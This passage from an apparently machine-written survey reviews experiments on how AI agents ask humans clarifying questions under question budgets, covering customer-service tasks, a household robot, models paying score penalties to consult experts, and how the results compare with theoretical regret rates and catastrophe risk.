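| Airline | 3.7 | 10.5 | 20% | 55% | 65% |
| Telecom | 2.6 | 7.6 | 34% | 71% | 76% |
| Shopping | 1.3 | 16.4 | 93% | 101% | 96% |
| Average | 2.8 | 14.0 | 49% | 71% | 80% |

One question was nearly enough for shopping because a single message can ask about size, price and color together. The airline figures are very uncertain. With one question, the 95% interval runs from −23% to 45%.

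The models differed greatly in how much their questions helped. In telecom support with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Models also asked too little in the shopping tasks, where they discovered only 31% of the customer's unstated requirements even without a limit. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports a recall of 49% for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on software and database tasks.

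A budget has to be a hard cap to work reliably. Zhang and colleagues estimated the burden on the customer from the number and quality of the models' questions. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced this burden by 16%, while capping them at three questions reduced it by 36%.

Penalizing questions during training can also fail to keep an agent within its budget. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot to fetch a particular object, such as a cup, from among several similar ones. By default, they penalized every question beyond the minimum needed to identify the object. In unfamiliar homes, the robot succeeded 89.8% of the time but asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary. Success rates rose when they allowed one, two or four extra questions without a penalty. Robots trained never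 to ask did hardly better than chance.

Telling a model the penalty for asking doesn't guarantee sensible behavior either. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models could answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert for a penalty. Even when the penalty was so high that asking was certain to lower their score, they asked in 20% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

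### How the curves compare with the theory

In the customer-service experiment, the loss relative to unlimited questions was 7.1 points with one question, 4.0 with two and 2.8 with three. If the loss were proportional to 1/√B, the general label-efficient rate for B questions, it would fall from 7.1 to 5.0 and then 4.1. At 1/B, the rate when some policy is always right, it would fall to 3.6 and then 2.4. The measured values lie between these predictions, but with only three budgets and this much statistical uncertainty, it isn't clear which rate fits better.

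Any resemblance between the theorems and the customer-service results may also be a coincidence. In the theorems, later queries add less because the learner has already learned more about which policy is right. The customer-service models start over with each customer, and their later questions probably add less because they tend to ask the most useful ones first.

The curve for catastrophe has a different shape, because its guarantee is worthless below a threshold budget. The experiments show no such threshold. Even the first question helps, because they average over tasks and each failure that a question prevents raises the score. If Min and colleagues' agent instead had to complete ten independent tasks in a row, with any failure final, the learned rule's 62.5% success rate would give it a 0.9% chance of completing all ten. Always asking, with a 67.5% success rate, would give it a 2% chance.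 The learned rule would be less than half as likely to complete all ten, even though its average success rate is almost as high.

The experiments also break several assumptions of the theorems:

- **Learning from answers.** The agents in CoinRun and YRC-Bench use the expert's action for one step and learn nothing from it. They would need help just as often in the millionth level as in the first, so these studies can't test whether the share of rounds with a query can go to zero. Trinh and colleagues suggest learning from the answers as future work.
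- **Similar inputs.** The local generalization that Plaut and colleagues assume is doubtful in CoinRun, where moving the coin changes only a few pixels but can change the right action completely. If the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin, two such situations may even be at distance zero, and no finite L would then be large enough.
- **A mentor as the standard.** The best asking rules in CoinRun beat the mentor by combining its actions with the first agent's. A rule that always asked would have missed that gain, yet its regret against the mentor would be zero.
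- **Lasting effects.** An agent that fails in one of these tasks starts the next one unharmed. Within a task, though, help can have side effects. Min and colleagues report that frequent calls took the small model into situations its training hadn't covered, where it produced invalid actions.

Measuring rare catastrophes directly would require larger samples. If an agent completed 1,000 independent runs without a catastrophe, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk per run is below about 0.3%. At a risk of 0.3%, the agent would still have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in the next 1,000 runs.
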